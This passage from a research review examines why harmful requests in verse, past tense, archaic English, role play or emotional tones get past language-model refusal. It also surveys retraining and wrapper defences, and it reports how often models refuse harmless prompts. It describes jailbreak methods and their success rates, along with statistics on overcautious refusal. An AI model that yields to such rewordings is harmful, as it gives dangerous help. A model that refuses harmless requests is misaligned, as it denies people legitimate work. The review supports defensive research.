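Zhao and colleagues then calculated a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the request. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction to harmless requests could make a model refuse them. To tell the two effects apart, they also asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction switched answers about harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left them at "No".

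The test shows that the two directions have different effects. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because models also use "No" to refuse. The refusal direction might make "No" more likely, whatever the model's judgement. In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the team accepted that the direction may mainly produce refusal words instead of representing a decision to decline.

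For some jailbreak prompts, the harmfulness signal stayed strong while the refusal signal fell. A detector built from the harmfulness signal in a Qwen2 model classified persuasion prompts with 75% accuracy, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety filter. The model often had the information it needed to refuse these prompts but answered them anyway. This does not hold for every attack, since *HARC* describes jailbreaks as suppressing both signals before the model starts to answer.

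A model's moral knowledge and its refusal mechanism may be separate because they form at different stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tracked both in Olmo 3 7B, whose developers publish versions from throughout training. The study compared directions inside the model using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. By the end of pretraining, the directions that represent moral content had settled, with a similarity of 0.999 to their final pretraining form, and later training rotated them only once. The closest thing to a refusal direction at that stage had a similarity of only 0.155 to the finished model's refusal direction. Olmo had therefore learned a good deal about right and wrong from ordinary text, but later training built its refusal mechanism mostly from scratch.

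Reblitz-Richardson then replaced parts of Olmo's internal state with the corresponding parts from a matched request, to see which ones affected refusal. Replacing more of the moral content had a growing effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off after a single component that signals harm was replaced. Olmo's refusals therefore seem to depend on only a narrow part of what it represents about morality.

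This causal test covered one model and 42 pairs of requests. A less thorough check found that refusal in Llama 3.1 8B drew on broader moral content, and the result for Qwen was unclear. The exploratory study *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports that harmfulness directions from late pretraining had modest effects on the finished model, while those from later training had much stronger effects. Some representation of harm therefore exists before safety training, but its link to behaviour strengthens afterwards.

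These findings fit mismatched generalization and show how the mismatch could arise. But neither study of Olmo varied the style of the requests, so they don't show that verse exploits the mismatch.

### Explaining individual failures

Averaging over many attacks can hide differences in how they work, so Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, tried to explain each failure separately. They started with pairs of requests in which a model had refused the original but answered a reworded version, then looked for the smallest set of internal changes that would make the model refuse the reworded version too.

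LOCA makes its changes to the model's activations interpretable by using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. It estimates which feature, at which token, would do most to restore the first output token of the original refusal. It then sets that feature to its value in the refused request, recalculates and repeats.

In Llama 3.1 8B, six to eight such changes in the early layers were enough on average. In Gemma 3 27B, about nine were enough from the middle layers onward. Two earlier methods often failed even after 20 changes.

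In Llama's early layers, the most useful changes were mostly at tokens in the request, both words and punctuation. In the middle layers, they shifted to punctuation and to the formatting tokens after the request. The exact wording therefore seems to matter early, before the model combines the result into a refusal signal. Verse changes both words and punctuation, so it could interfere at either stage.

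A single cause may not explain why a prompt gets past refusal. Kumar and Ahuja examined a role-play prompt that had led Llama to answer a request about illegal firearms. They restored refusal by strengthening one middle-layer feature, normally active for harmful requests, and weakening another, most active for harmless requests about writing code. The role play had apparently made the request look less harmful and more like ordinary technical work.

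Kumar and Ahuja are cautious about such interpretations. When they repeated the analysis in an early layer, one of the changes that restored refusal seemed to strengthen a harmless concept, which they could not explain. Their main measure also checks only the first token of the reply, which does not always show whether the model refuses. Still, the method could help explain why particular poems get past refusal. One might succeed because a metaphor hides the harm, and another because the model starts treating the request as a literary exercise.

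This second possibility would require the model to represent literary form in a way that affects its behavior. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found such representations for stories. They looked for features that became more active as texts became more story-like, according to ratings of the characters, sequence of events and setting. They found 1,211 of these features in Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.1% of those they examined.

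Removing these features made the model worse at predicting text, and the damage was greater for more story-like passages (a correlation of 0.84, against 0.04 for removing random features). The model's own stories also became less story-like, but their general quality fell too. Many of the features responded to punctuation and the ends of sentences, so they may capture some surface habits of storytelling as well as narrative itself.

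Liu and colleagues' method could help explain why folktales weaken refusal, although they did not test refusal themselves. If removing the story features made a model refuse a harmful request, written as a folktale, that it had previously answered, this would be evidence that the genre itself had weakened refusal. Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest a similar experiment for verse, in which researchers would look for a "poetic" direction and test whether weakening it restores refusal.

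### Which explanations this evidence favours

The loss of trigger words has the best direct support among the rival explanations for why verse lowers refusal. Restoring explicit terms to the poems changed the model's answers, and the apparent effect of adding rhyme to prose came from milder vocabulary. Both results come from one small experiment on one model, but they agree with Golchin and Wetter's finding that models answer many harmful requests once the alarming words are gone.

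Ambiguity could also explain this result, because an explicit word makes a poem clearer as well as more alarming. The team did not try clarifying a poem's meaning with a neutral sentence, a test that would help separate the two effects.

The evidence for mismatched generalization is broader but less direct. Refusal in Olmo 3 depends on a narrow signal created in later training, and models can represent a request in a language such as Swahili as harmful and still not refuse it. But changing the language of a request alters it much more than putting it in verse, and Xu found that plain translation into classical Chinese barely affected refusal. An unfamiliar style therefore doesn't always stop safety training from working.

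Competing objectives and a harmless frame both remain plausible explanations. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can detect that a request is harmful and still answer it, as the competing-objectives explanation requires. The role-play case fits the harmless-frame explanation, but neither result involves verse.

A more direct test would measure the harmfulness and refusal signals for the same request in plain prose, in verse, and in verse with the explicit words restored. If both signals weaken in verse and recover when the words are restored, the model probably failed to recognize the harm in the metaphors. If only the refusal signal weakens in verse, the missing explicit words can't be the main cause, and competing objectives or a gap in safety training would be more likely.

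## What safety training on varied styles achieves

The simplest of three aims in this research is to add the styles that safety training has left out. The other two are to train a model to respond to a reworded request as it would to the plain one, and to train it to work out what the user is asking for before responding.

| Aim | What enters training | What the objective rewards | How it can fail |
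|---|---|---|---|
| Cover more styles | Requests in several styles, with refusals for the harmful ones and helpful replies for the rest | Giving the reply in the example | The model learns only those styles, or refuses everything written in them |
| Make the response invariant to style | Pairs of prompts that make one request in plain and altered wording | Treating the altered version like the plain one | The model ignores differences that matter |
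| Reason about the request | Requests with written reasoning about what they ask and whether answering is safe | Sound reasoning followed by a safe reply | The model reasons its way to a harmful answer |

A model trained to refuse harmful requests written as sonnets will probably refuse them, but developers also need to know whether it will refuse those written as ballads or folktales. The most informative test of any of these methods therefore uses a style absent from the training data.

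### Adding the missing wording

Even a change as small as tense can make a model more likely to answer a harmful request. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. An attack succeeded if any of up to 20 versions of a request drew an unsafe answer. The success rate rose from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o and from zero to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Questions about the future were less effective, at 61% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude. With only one past-tense version per request, GPT-4o's rate was 57%.

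Those models are now old, but the training experiment that followed clearly shows the trade-offs of training a model to refuse harmful requests in one more kind of wording. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, 394 in total, each paired with the same one-sentence refusal. They mixed these with ordinary conversations in four proportions, then tested each version of the model on the other 50 requests. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about the same topics as the harmful ones.

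| Share of refusals in the added training data | ASR, past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Every mix contained the same number of refusals, and only the amount of ordinary conversation changed, from about 19,300 examples in the 2% mix to about 900 in the 30% mix. So over-refusal rose tenfold because the model saw fewer examples of normal helpfulness. Raising the share of refusals from 2% to 5% removed the remaining unsafe answers but nearly quadrupled over-refusal. With only 50 test requests, a measured attack success rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

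The experiment shows that a few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse new requests in a wording it was trained on. It does not show whether the model would also refuse them in other wordings, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the retrained models only in the present and past tenses. They already had the requests in the future tense, so they could easily have tested one unseen wording. They also did not measure how often the models refused harmless questions about history, where this training seems most likely to do damage.

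WildJailbreak, a dataset that Jiang, Rao and colleagues released in 2024, has a better design for limiting such damage. Its four kinds of example combine plain or adversarial wording with harmful or harmless intent. The important addition is the harmless adversarial examples, which look like attempts to get past refusal but ask for something acceptable, so a model cannot do well by refusing every prompt with an elaborate story around it. A training set for verse would likewise need harmless poems with helpful replies. However, WildJailbreak's variety comes from the tactics people use against chatbots, and it was not built to cover literary styles.

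### Matching safety examples to the style of other training data

Safety examples in a given style may be needed most when a model is also learning that style for ordinary work. A law firm, for example, might fine-tune (further train) a finished model on thousands of harmless legal documents. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) found in *When Style Breaks Safety* that fine-tuning on harmless text in one style can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests in that style. Their method, SafeStyle, adds a few safety examples in the same style to the training data.

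"Style" here means the form of answer that a request asks for, such as a poem, a news story or a reply in Shakespearean English. The prompts themselves are in plain prose, unlike requests written in verse or archaic language. Their demands resemble the ones about form that Wei and colleagues used to create competing objectives.

Asking a model to answer in a particular style or format can have large effects without any fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues added six such demands to 50 harmful requests and tested 36 models. Asking for Shakespearean English raised the average ASR by 28.7 percentage points, with increases in 31 of the models. Asking for a poem raised the average by 10.2 points, and asking for a list raised it by 1.5. An archaic register can therefore matter a good deal when the model has to write in it, even though Xu found that a plain translation into classical Chinese made little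 difference.

The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 harmless instructions in each style and tested it on 2,134 harmful requests in the same style. The table shows how many percentage points ASR changed after fine-tuning. "Ordinary" safety examples kept their original, varied wording, while "matched" ones asked for the style being tested.

| Style | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | Matched safety examples |
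|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Fifty matched examples were enough to produce these results. A likely explanation is that thousands of harmless requests for poems teach the model to comply when asked for a poem, and a few refusals in the same form break that association. Matching mattered little for lists but a great deal for poems and Shakespearean English.

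Xiao and colleagues correctly report that SafeStyle was the only method that fully preserved safety in all three of the models they fine-tuned on poems, but this makes its advantage look slightly larger than it was. A rival method, which limits how far fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of a reply, kept the ASR for poems within 0.6 points of its original level in every model and needed no poems in its safety data. However, models trained with the rival method improved less at writing in the requested style.

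This study also comes closest to testing transfer between styles. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on poems, they added safety examples written either as poems or in one of the other styles. Only the poem examples fully prevented the rise in attack success rate, so refusals learned in one style gave incomplete protection in another.

A second test gives a more favourable but less clear result. After Llama was fine-tuned on legal documents, its average ASR across all six styles rose by 56.3 points without safety examples, but fell by 1.5 points with matched examples and by 0.9 with ordinary ones. Both kinds of example therefore stopped the damage from spreading to styles missing from training, and matching made almost no difference to the average.

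The average also includes the legal style, where matched examples lowered the ASR by 8.6 points. That alone would lower a six-style average by 1.4 points, which leaves almost no change in the other five styles. By the same calculation, ordinary examples lowered the ASR in those five styles by about 3 points. These estimates assume that both sets of figures come from the same trained models. The results for news stories cast some doubt on that, because they would then imply that fine-tuning without safety examples lowered the ASR in the other styles.

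### Training the response to stay the same

Adding styles to safety training one by one requires a developer to think of each style and supply a suitable reply. Consistency training requires no newly written replies, because it trains the model to respond to an altered request as it responded to the plain version. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared two forms of this method on Google's Gemma and Gemini models.

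Let x be a plain harmful request and x′ the same request inside a jailbreak, such as a role-play scenario. For output consistency, the original model first writes a response y to x. Training then makes y more likely as a response to x′ by minimizing

L(output) = −Σ log p(yₜ | x′, earlier tokens of y)

If the model refuses x, it learns to give that same refusal to x′. The other form, activation consistency, compares the model's internal state on the two prompts and ignores the reply:

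L(activation) = average of ‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h₀(x) is the original model's activation for the plain request x, and h(x′) is the activation for x′ in the model being trained. The average covers every layer but only the tokens that x and x′ share at the end of the prompt, because training on all positions made the model behave erratically.

Irpan and colleagues built training pairs from HarmBench requests and kept only the pairs where the model refused the plain version but answered the jailbreak. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. They measured ASR on jailbreaks from ClearHarm and WildGuardTest, and how often the model answered harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from XSTest and WildJailbreak. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in per cent.

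| Training | ASR, ClearHarm | ASR, WildGuardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Output consistency | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Activation consistency | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Preference tuning | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| Replies from an older Gemini model | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |

Training for output consistency nearly eliminated Gemini's unsafe answers on ClearHarm, but the model then declined about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Training for activation consistency reduced helpfulness less on those prompts but gave much weaker protection. Training on the model's own replies had no clear advantage here, since an older model's replies left Gemini far more willing to answer the harmless prompts, with an attack success rate (ASR) only somewhat higher. The loss of helpfulness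 also varied between models. In Gemma 3 27B, output consistency lowered the ASR on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0% and left the XSTest result unchanged at 93.0%. The harmless sets contained only 86 and 105 prompts, so differences of a few points between methods mean little.

The choice of training pairs probably explains much of the over-refusal. Every pair began with a request that the model had refused, so the correct reply to a jailbreak-style prompt was always a refusal. A model can meet that objective by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when it would answer the plain request. Teaching invariance would also require pairs in which the plain request is harmless and the model helps with both versions. Irpan and colleagues left such pairs out to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding them would reduce over-refusal.

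The test set included both jailbreaks used in training and new ones, but only the combined result is reported. A model could do well on familiar jailbreaks and badly on new ones, and the average would not show it.

Applying either method to verse would also raise new problems. A jailbreak usually surrounds a request with extra text, whereas a poem replaces the request. A poem and its prose original might therefore share only the formatting tokens that follow the user's message. That would leave activation consistency with very little to compare, although Zhao and colleagues found that the state at the end of the prompt reflects whether a model is about to refuse. Output consistency doesn't depend on shared tokens, but it could train away behaviour that people may want, such as answering a rhymed request for a bread recipe in rhyme.

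### Consistency training on the model's own answers

In output consistency training, the original model writes the target replies once, before training starts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that a model trained in this way tends to memorize those replies, and that it generalizes poorly and loses ability as a result. In their version, the model in training (the student) writes a new reply to the jailbreak x′ at every step. A frozen copy of the original model (the teacher) sees the plain request x and scores each token of the student's reply. The difference for token t is

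δₜ = log p(student)(yₜ | x′, earlier tokens) − log p(teacher)(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

Suppose the student starts a harmful answer with a token it gives a probability of 0.60, while the teacher, which receives the plain request, gives that token 0.03. Then δ = log(0.60 ÷ 0.03), or about 3, and training makes the token less likely. If both give it 0.60, δ is zero and the token's probability doesn't need to change. Averaged over the student's own replies, δ estimates the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Training reduces this divergence. The method uses no prewritten correct replies, so it can only work if the teacher already refuses the plain request.

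The team trained three open models on 100 HarmBench requests paired with jailbroken versions, and tested them on 100 different requests altered in the same way.

| Model | ASR before training (%) | ASR, output consistency (%) | ASR, on-policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 4 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36 | 0 | 1 |

These differences are too small to separate the methods. In a harder test, the researchers trained an attacking model against each defended model in turn. The attacker succeeded on an average of 97% of the test requests against the untrained models. With output consistency, it succeeded on about 12% against Qwen3-4B and 4% against Qwen3-8B, compared with 0% and 1% with the on-policy version. The two methods were about equal on gpt-oss-20b.

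Han and colleagues summarize this test inconsistently. Their abstract says that output consistency blocked 87% of these attacks, the introduction says that the attacker succeeded on 87% of the requests, and the results section gives an average attack success rate of 5%. The rates for the individual models agree with the 5%, so the on-policy method has a modest advantage in this test.

The on-policy method's advantage in preserving ability seems larger. After jailbreak training with output consistency, gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on tests of graduate-level science, instruction following and competition mathematics, while the on-policy version kept much more of its ability. The comparison is not quite fair, because output consistency used a learning rate ten times higher, so each training step could change the model much more. Output consistency also used one stored reply per request, while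 the on-policy method generated three or eight new ones each time it used a request. Either difference could have contributed to the low scores.

A second experiment, on sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion), used more similar learning rates and supports the same conclusion. Conventional consistency training lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on the three tests by 15 to 35 points, while the on-policy version kept them within about 7 points of the original model's.

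That test is some evidence of generalization, because the attacking model could find wordings that training had not included. But it does not measure generalization to a new style, because the 100 training requests and 100 test requests came from the same kind of automatic rewriting, and Han and colleagues did not hold out verse, archaic English or any other recognizable style.

### Teaching the model to reason about the request

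Methods based on reasoning do not need an example of every style, provided that the model can restate an unusual request in plain terms and judge the restated version. Wang and colleagues found that a refusal-trained Llama model would often refuse an unfamiliar attack in at least one of 128 attempts, and they wanted to make it refuse on the first. They blame the training examples, because a stock refusal is so easy to learn that the model can rely on superficial features of the request without using what it knows about harm. When they plotted the model's internal states, plain harmful requests were clearly separate from harmless ones, but the unfamiliar attacks were mixed in with the harmless requests.

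Their method, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, creates training examples in four steps:

1. The researchers put written guidelines in front of a plainly worded harmful request. The guidelines tell a model to consider several lines of reasoning, reflect on them and score how safe they are.
2. The model writes its reasoning and a final reply.
3. One model checks that the reasoning follows the guidelines, another checks that the reply is a refusal, and the researchers discard examples that fail either check.
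4. They delete the guidelines from the prompt and train on what is left.

The objective rewards reproducing both the reasoning and the refusal from the request alone:

L = −log p(reasoning and reply | request without guidelines)

In early trials, the model sometimes reasoned correctly about an attack and gave it a suitable safety score, but still failed to refuse. The team therefore required the model to end its reasoning by drafting a refusal that took the score into account. The studies of models' internal signals also found that models could recognize harm without refusing.

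The harmful training requests were plainly worded, while the tests included a cipher, past-tense questions, persuasion and role play, so the attacks took unfamiliar forms. Wang and colleagues report that reasoning significantly improved refusal of these attacks. None of the unfamiliar forms was literary, though, and a model that can restate a past-tense question might still misread a metaphor.

*Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI used a similar approach on a much larger scale to train its o-series reasoning models. Developers trained a model to be helpful without any safety data. They then gave it the relevant safety policy with each prompt, recorded its reasoning and replies, and trained it on these with the policy removed. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with rewards from a model that had the policy. The trained model has to recall and apply the policy without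 being given it.

In an example from OpenAI, o1 receives a request in a simple letter cipher. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, identifies it as seeking help to evade the police, and refuses. This is how the method is supposed to work on a style shift, because the model evaluates the decoded text rather than the cipher. One example is not enough to show how often it works. OpenAI also reports strong generalization to situations outside the training data, but does not say in its summary whether developers had left encoded or foreign-language prompts out of training, so the example is weak evidence of generalization to an unseen style.

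Outside tests suggest that reasoning did not solve the problem in early o-series models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also ran their past-tense attack on o1-mini and o1-preview, and the attack success rate reached 84% and 78% over 20 attempts. In successful attacks, the model often acknowledged in its reasoning summary that the request might be harmful, then justified answering by treating it as a historical question. A literary frame could lead to the same kind of justification.

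These rates probably overstate the danger. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that the judge counted many answers as successes even though they were generic or lacked details an attacker would need. The past tense also got more requests past separate filters, which blocked 78% of the present-tense requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

In June 2026 OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction also improved results on independent tests of deception, honesty and sycophancy. Those tests differed from the training in domain and task, which shows that training can carry over between subjects, but OpenAI did not set out to test differences in style.

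### Judging the answer instead of the request

If wording can mislead a model about a request's purpose, developers can train the model to pay more attention to what its answer would make possible. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Its opening example, which is close to a style shift, compares how o3, an earlier reasoning model, responded to two differently worded requests for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics. The model fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

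Safe-completion training builds on deliberative alignment. In the first stage, the model learns to choose among a full answer, a safe answer limited to general information, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores how helpful the response is (h) and another scores how well it follows the safety policy (s), both from 0 to 1. The final reward is

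r = h × s

Suppose a detailed harmful answer has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.2 and s = 1, and a safe general answer has h = 0.7 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.2 and 0.7, so the model gets the highest reward by giving as much help as the policy allows. Refusal training would instead reward it for correctly choosing whether to comply or refuse.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in the kind of safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. The version with safe-completion training gave safer answers when a prompt could have had either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and was about as safe as the other version when the purpose was clear. Its safe answers were also more helpful, and its failures were less severe.

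Training models to give safe completions is promising for verse because dangerous instructions are equally dangerous whether the request was a poem or a plain sentence. But Yuan and colleagues grouped their prompts by intent and did not vary the style. GPT-5 resisted verse fairly well in the tests by Bisconti and colleagues, but nobody has published a refusal-trained version of it for comparison, so we cannot tell from its results what safe completions contributed.

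The method also depends on how well the reward model judges answers in unusual forms. If the reward model often misses harmful content in verse, training will reward the language model for producing it. Developers would need to check the reward model separately in each style.

### Varying the refusals instead of the requests

Safety examples can also vary in how the reply is written. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) divided typical refusals into a stock statement, such as an apology for being unable to help, and a rationale that explains the problem. They trained four open base models on 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary instructions, and varied only the replies to the harmful requests.

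The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The harmless prompts, such as a question about where to "shoot" a good photo, resemble harmful ones. The last column gives the share of harmful requests from AdvBench and from a smaller set, MaliciousInstruct, that the model answered.

| Reply to harmful requests in training | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then rationale | 40% | 2% and 2% |
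| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 45% | 2% and 4% |
| One of 15 varied statements, then rationale | 55% | 2% and 2% |
| Rationale alone | 65% | 2% and 6% |
| Rationale alone, naming the requested act | 75% | 4% and 5% |

Varying the opening statement reduced false refusals, but removing it reduced them more. Even a friendly opening that didn't mention refusal led to many false refusals, which suggests that repeating an opening is itself a cause. Kim and Kim think models learn to connect a fixed opening with superficial cues in the request.

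They tested this by adding the stock statement only when a harmful training request contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless prompts containing it, compared with 88% after training on rationales alone. When the word was "money", it answered 36%, compared with 60%. This is further evidence that refusal can become attached to individual words, and it may help explain why the single repeated refusal in the past-tense experiment caused so much over-refusal.

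Better explanations did not make the models much harder to attack. Across four sets of requests that included jailbreaks, Llama complied with 20% after training on rationales alone and 21% when the statement was present. Mistral 7B complied with 15% and 16%, respectively. So this change mainly benefits people with harmless requests. Kim and Kim used the same training requests throughout and did not test literary styles, so their study provides little evidence about whether varied requests would help.

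### Training on some literary styles and testing on others

None of these studies trained a model to refuse harmful requests in some literary styles and then tested it in others. SafeStyle comes closest, but its styles concern the form of the answer rather than the wording of the request.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run on a current open model. Researchers would start from a version without safety training, so that they know exactly which styles its refusal training includes. They would collect harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects, and set aside 400 of each for testing. People would write or check versions of every request in five styles, such as verse, folktale, archaic English, legal prose and stream of consciousness. Each condition would use the same number of training examples, half of them harmless.

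| Training condition | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Plain wording only | How well refusal carries over with no special effort |
| Several plain paraphrases | Whether any variety in wording helps |
| Four styles, leaving out the test style | Whether training transfers to an unseen style |
| The test style itself | How much direct coverage can achieve |

The researchers would leave out each style in turn. Verse should count as one style for this purpose, since a model trained on sonnets and tested on ballads has not met a very different form. They could express the result as

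transfer = (ASR after plain training − ASR with the style left out) ÷ (ASR after plain training − ASR after training on the style)

If the three rates were 45%, 20% and 5%, transfer would be 25 ÷ 40, or about 0.63, so training on other styles would have given nearly two thirds of the benefit of training on the test style. With 400 harmful test requests, the margin of error on each rate would be at most about 5 points. The ratio would mean little for a style in which plain training already worked well, because the denominator would be close to zero.

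The team would also need to measure over-refusal and comprehension in the unseen style, and have people check a sample of the judge's labels in every style. They could then compare the three aims directly by repeating the experiment with ordinary refusals, consistency training and reasoning.

Each literary version should come in two forms, one that keeps the explicit harmful words and one that replaces them with imagery. If models fail mainly because trigger words are missing, safety training on plain-language requests should already work for the first form, and training on imagery in four styles should help with imagery in the fifth. If the literary form itself causes the failures, the attack success rate after plain-language training should be high even when the explicit words remain, and the benefit of training on other styles would depend on how closely they resemble the one left out.

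## Defences that do not retrain the model, and their cost to ordinary users

A company that builds a product on another company's model often can't retrain it. Developers who can retrain a model may want protection against the failures that remain after training. Both can add software around the model that rewrites a request in plain wording before the model answers it (style neutralization), blocks requests that a classifier flags as likely harmful, or checks the answer before the user sees it.

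| Defence | What the software must understand | How an unusual style can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the request | All of the request, well enough to restate it | The rewriting model misreads a metaphor, drops the harmful part or refuses to rewrite |
| Classifying the request | Enough to tell whether it is harmful | A harmful request has no familiar signs of harm, or a harmless one looks like a disguise |
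| Checking the answer | Whether the answer gives dangerous help | The answer is also in verse or code, and makes sense only beside the request |

Rewriting is the hardest task for the software. A rewriting model might turn the poem about the hot oven and the foaming yeast into "How long should I bake a loaf?" and lose the request for a recipe.

### Rewriting the request in neutral wording

Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, tested style neutralization on changes of tone. They took 156 harmful prompts from MultiJail, 156 from JailbreakHub and 200 from HarmBench, and put each into eleven emotional and social tones, rather than literary forms: angry, curious, desperate, fearful, flattering, kind, passive-aggressive, polite, sad, scolding and threatening. They made one set of versions with a fixed template for each tone and had GPT-4.1 write a second, more natural set. They tested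 sixteen models, mostly open ones from 2024, along with GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.

The attack success rate (ASR) rose most for Llama 3.2 3B, from 7.0% on the original HarmBench prompts to 64.5% on GPT-4.1's versions. Panda and Rai then had GPT-4.1 restate the toned prompts neutrally before the models saw them. For Llama 3.3 70B on HarmBench, the ASR was 10.5% for the original prompts, 63.0% for the toned prompts and 14.0% after neutralization. The table averages their results over the sixteen models.

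| Prompt set | Original (%) | Template (%) | GPT-4.1 rewrite (%) | Neutralized (%) | Each tone separately (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 5 | 20 | 29 | 8 | 3 to 7 |
| JailbreakHub | 32 | 45 | 49 | 6 | 10 to 13 |
| HarmBench | 10 | 20 | 36 | 11 | 2 to 14 |

The large increases probably overstate the effect of tone. On HarmBench, the most effective tone, curiosity, had an attack success rate of only 13.8%, so the 36% can't be an average over the tones. It is probably the share of prompts for which at least one of eleven versions drew an unsafe answer, while the original wording was tried only once. If each version had an independent 4% chance of success, about 36% of prompts would succeed at least once. If so, the 36% is a reasonable estimate of what someone willing to try eleven tones could achieve. The average effect of a single tone on HarmBench seems to be a few percentage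 points at most.

On JailbreakHub, each tone on its own scored well below the original wording. Either adding a tone often made those prompts less effective, or the two sets of figures use different denominators.

Neutralization also lowered the average ASR on JailbreakHub to 6%, compared with 32% for the original prompts, so GPT-4.1 must have removed more than the tone. JailbreakHub collects jailbreak prompts shared online, and GPT-4.1 may have cut the role play or other instructions surrounding the requests. That would make neutralization more useful as a defence, but it weakens Panda and Rai's argument that the fall in unsafe answers shows that tone was the cause. GPT-4.1 may also have softened some requests or refused to restate them, in which case the target model's safe reply to a harmless prompt would have counted as a success for the defence.

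Panda and Rai report results only for harmful prompts, so their experiment can't show how much neutralization harms ordinary users, and they did not test it on verse or archaic English. In *TEMPER*, neutralizing emotional maths problems restored much of the accuracy that small models had lost, so a light rewrite can help people with harmless questions. A heavier rewrite could make the model useless to people who ask about the wording itself. For example, the model can't tell a poet whether a line of a sonnet scans if it receives only a paraphrase, or tell a scholar what a word meant in a sermon of 1610 if the rewriting model has already replaced it with a modern one.

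### Using the rewritten request only as a test

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, propose a guard that avoids this loss. They want a model that responds safely to one form of a request to respond safely to every other form with the same meaning. Their guard works in four steps:

1. A model restates the request in plain English without answering it.
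2. The main model replies to the restated request.
3. If that reply is a refusal, the user receives it.
4. Otherwise, the main model answers the original request.

The poet would therefore still get an answer about the sonnet. The guard is slow and expensive because it needs up to three replies from a model instead of one. If the restatement of a poem loses the harmful meaning, the main model receives the original poem with no further protection. Broomfield and colleagues recommend a rewriting model at least as capable as the main one, and they used GPT-4o for both in their experiment.

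They tested the guard on harmful instructions whose key words were spread over several images, using the two arrangements that had worked best against GPT-4o. They also presented 90 harmless instructions in both arrangements, making 180 harmless prompts. For comparison, they ran NeMo Guardrails, an open toolkit from Nvidia that has a language model check each request against a written policy.

| Defence around GPT-4o | ASR (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
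|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 13 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 7 | 42 |
| Rewriting guard | 6 | 17 |

The rewriting guard stopped about as many attacks as NeMo, with far fewer false refusals. The increase from 13% to 17% is about eight prompts and could be due to chance. The guard's results are encouraging for inputs that a model can restate reliably, but reading words from images takes much less interpretation than working out a metaphor.

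Safety training alone can also make a model refuse many unusual but harmless inputs. Without any guard, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69.44% of the harmless image prompts (125 of 180), GPT-4o mini refused 64% and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 23%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had the lowest attack success rate on the matching harmful prompts, at 13%. Broomfield and colleagues suggest that models may see ciphers more often in safety training than in pretraining, and so learn to treat the form as a sign of harm. These figures come from image puzzles and models more than two years old, so they can't be used to estimate how often a current model refuses harmless poems.

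### Filters that read only the request

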